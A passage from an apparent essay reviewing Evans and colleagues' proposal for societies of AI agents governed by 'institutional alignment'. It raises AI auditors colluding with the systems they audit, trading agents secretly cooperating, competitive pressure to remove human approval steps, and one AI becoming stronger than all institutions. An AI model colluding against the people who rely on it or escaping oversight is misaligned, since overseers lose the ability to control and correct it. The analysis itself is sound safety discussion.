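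This has worked well in games. A program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent at its own level, whereas a beginner who played only against a grandmaster would lose every game and never find out which moves were good. AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, played against several groups of opponents with different styles, so it couldn't succeed by learning to beat just one of them.

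But in contests where one player's gain is the other's loss, learning eventually stalls as both players settle on a few strong strategies. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote in 2024 that programs with many agents still couldn't make one innovation lead to another indefinitely, as human culture has. They think AI will need lasting relationships and larger collective units as well as competition. Their argument suggests that a society of agents would be useful, but it doesn't require any of them to be human.

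### How different are a thousand copies?

People in a group often correct one another because they make different mistakes. Suppose each member of a committee has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and the committee decides by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, a committee of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a committee of 101 about 98% of the time. If all 101 members make the same mistakes, the committee is right only 60% of the time, as often as one member.

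Copies of one AI model are somewhere in between. They have the same parameters and so tend to share blind spots, but chance and different instructions can lead them to different answers. If the 101 members all answered alike on half the questions and independently on the rest, the committee would be right about 79% of the time. A company could do better by using models from different developers, though these have often learned from much of the same text.

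Copies may also have the same owner. A thousand agents that one company runs for one purpose may act less like a society than like one very large employee. Evans and colleagues describe corporations as collective agents, but they give no reason to expect power over AI agents to be spread among many owners. How widely it is spread depends on laws, markets and the cost of computers, not on the history of primate groups.

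AI agents also exchange information far faster than people do. Reading a 100,000-word report aloud takes about eleven hours, while an AI agent can take in the same text in minutes or less. Agents that run on the same model can share whatever they have written down almost immediately. People remain separate thinkers partly because they share so little of what they know. If agents shared nearly everything, it would be harder to draw a boundary between their minds.

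Faster exchange could also make the group less inventive. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, groups whose members could always see everyone else's work soon converged on similar solutions. A company could prevent this by keeping teams of agents apart for a while, so it is not a fixed limit.

### What agents have done together so far

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a poor example of such a society, though Evans and colleagues present it as an early glimpse of one. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of what agents write online, calls Moltbook a uniquely messy source. The study also couldn't rule out that some of the agents in the discussion on a related site, which hosts papers by AI agents, were people pretending. The most popular paper on that site compared agents to rain rather than a river, because each new instance begins with no memory of what earlier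 ones experienced. Agents that forget every meeting can't build the lasting relationships that Dunbar thinks large brains evolved to manage.

Much simpler agents give clearer evidence of learning from one another. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that agents trained by reward readily learn to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze, and can follow unfamiliar guides even in new surroundings.

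But copying alone adds nothing to what the group knows, because some agent has to discover something before others can copy it. Copying can even hold a group back. If discovery takes a lot of effort, imitators may do better than inventors, so fewer members invent and there is less worth copying.

### Would people remain members?

The essay says that humans will "remain in the loop". The theory of major transitions seems at first to support this, because transitions build on what came before. In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence*, a conversation between Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, Bratton observes that everything that came before us is still inside us.

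However, members of a larger unit can lose a great deal by staying inside it. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have survived for well over a billion years but have lost nearly all their genes and can't live on their own. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that units often become simpler after a transition. Simple members are easier to control, although intelligent ones may be more useful to the collective. González-Forero and Gardner's finding that cooperation shrinks brains is consistent with this.

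Nor does a growing society always keep the people who were there before, as the foragers of Denmark found when farmers arrived.

People could become a bottleneck even if nobody meant to exclude them. Suppose a team of AI agents completes a job in 100 steps of ten seconds each, which takes about 17 minutes. If a person has to approve every tenth step and takes an hour each time, the job takes more than ten hours, and the agents spend about 97% of it waiting. A company that removed the approvals could do the job about 37 times as fast. Its competitors would have a strong reason to remove theirs, even if they thought the approvals were valuable.

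Past institutions, including states, could do nothing without people. Clerks had some power because the accounts stopped when they stopped working. If AI agents can replace every clerk, people will need some other source of power, such as ownership, votes or control of the computers. We can't tell from the history of bureaucracy whether they will keep it.

### Courts and auditors for AI agents

Evans and colleagues don't think people will keep control automatically, and they propose institutions to help. Developers now shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and say it can't work for billions of agents. They want "institutional alignment", which relies more on roles and rules than on each agent's good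 character. A court, for example, works because everybody knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles.

AI systems would also check one another. A labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring software discriminates, and a court's AI might review risk assessments made by another branch of government's AI. Evans and colleagues think that otherwise officials with spreadsheets would have to try to catch AI trading systems secretly cooperating. They compare their plan to the American constitution, which divides power so that no part of government regulates itself.

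There is a good case for this. Rules for groups of agents would be useful even if a single powerful AI never appeared, and some of them, such as outside audits, would also help if one did.

But the proposal assumes that the auditors are independent, which is the hardest part. If an auditor and the system it audits are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same faults. Different models might still cooperate with each other against the people who rely on them. Someone also has to train the auditors, and so faces the original problem of giving an AI the right values.

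An auditor also needs the power to act on what it finds. Courts can restrain a company because the state is stronger. If one AI system, or one owner's collection of agents, became stronger than all the institutions around it, a well-designed set of roles wouldn't restrain it. Evans and colleagues largely avoid this case by calling the single giant mind a mistaken idea.

They also reveal little about how quickly the institutions would have to appear. The oldest surviving code of laws, from the Sumerian city of Ur, dates from about 2100 BC, some 1,300 years after the first writing.
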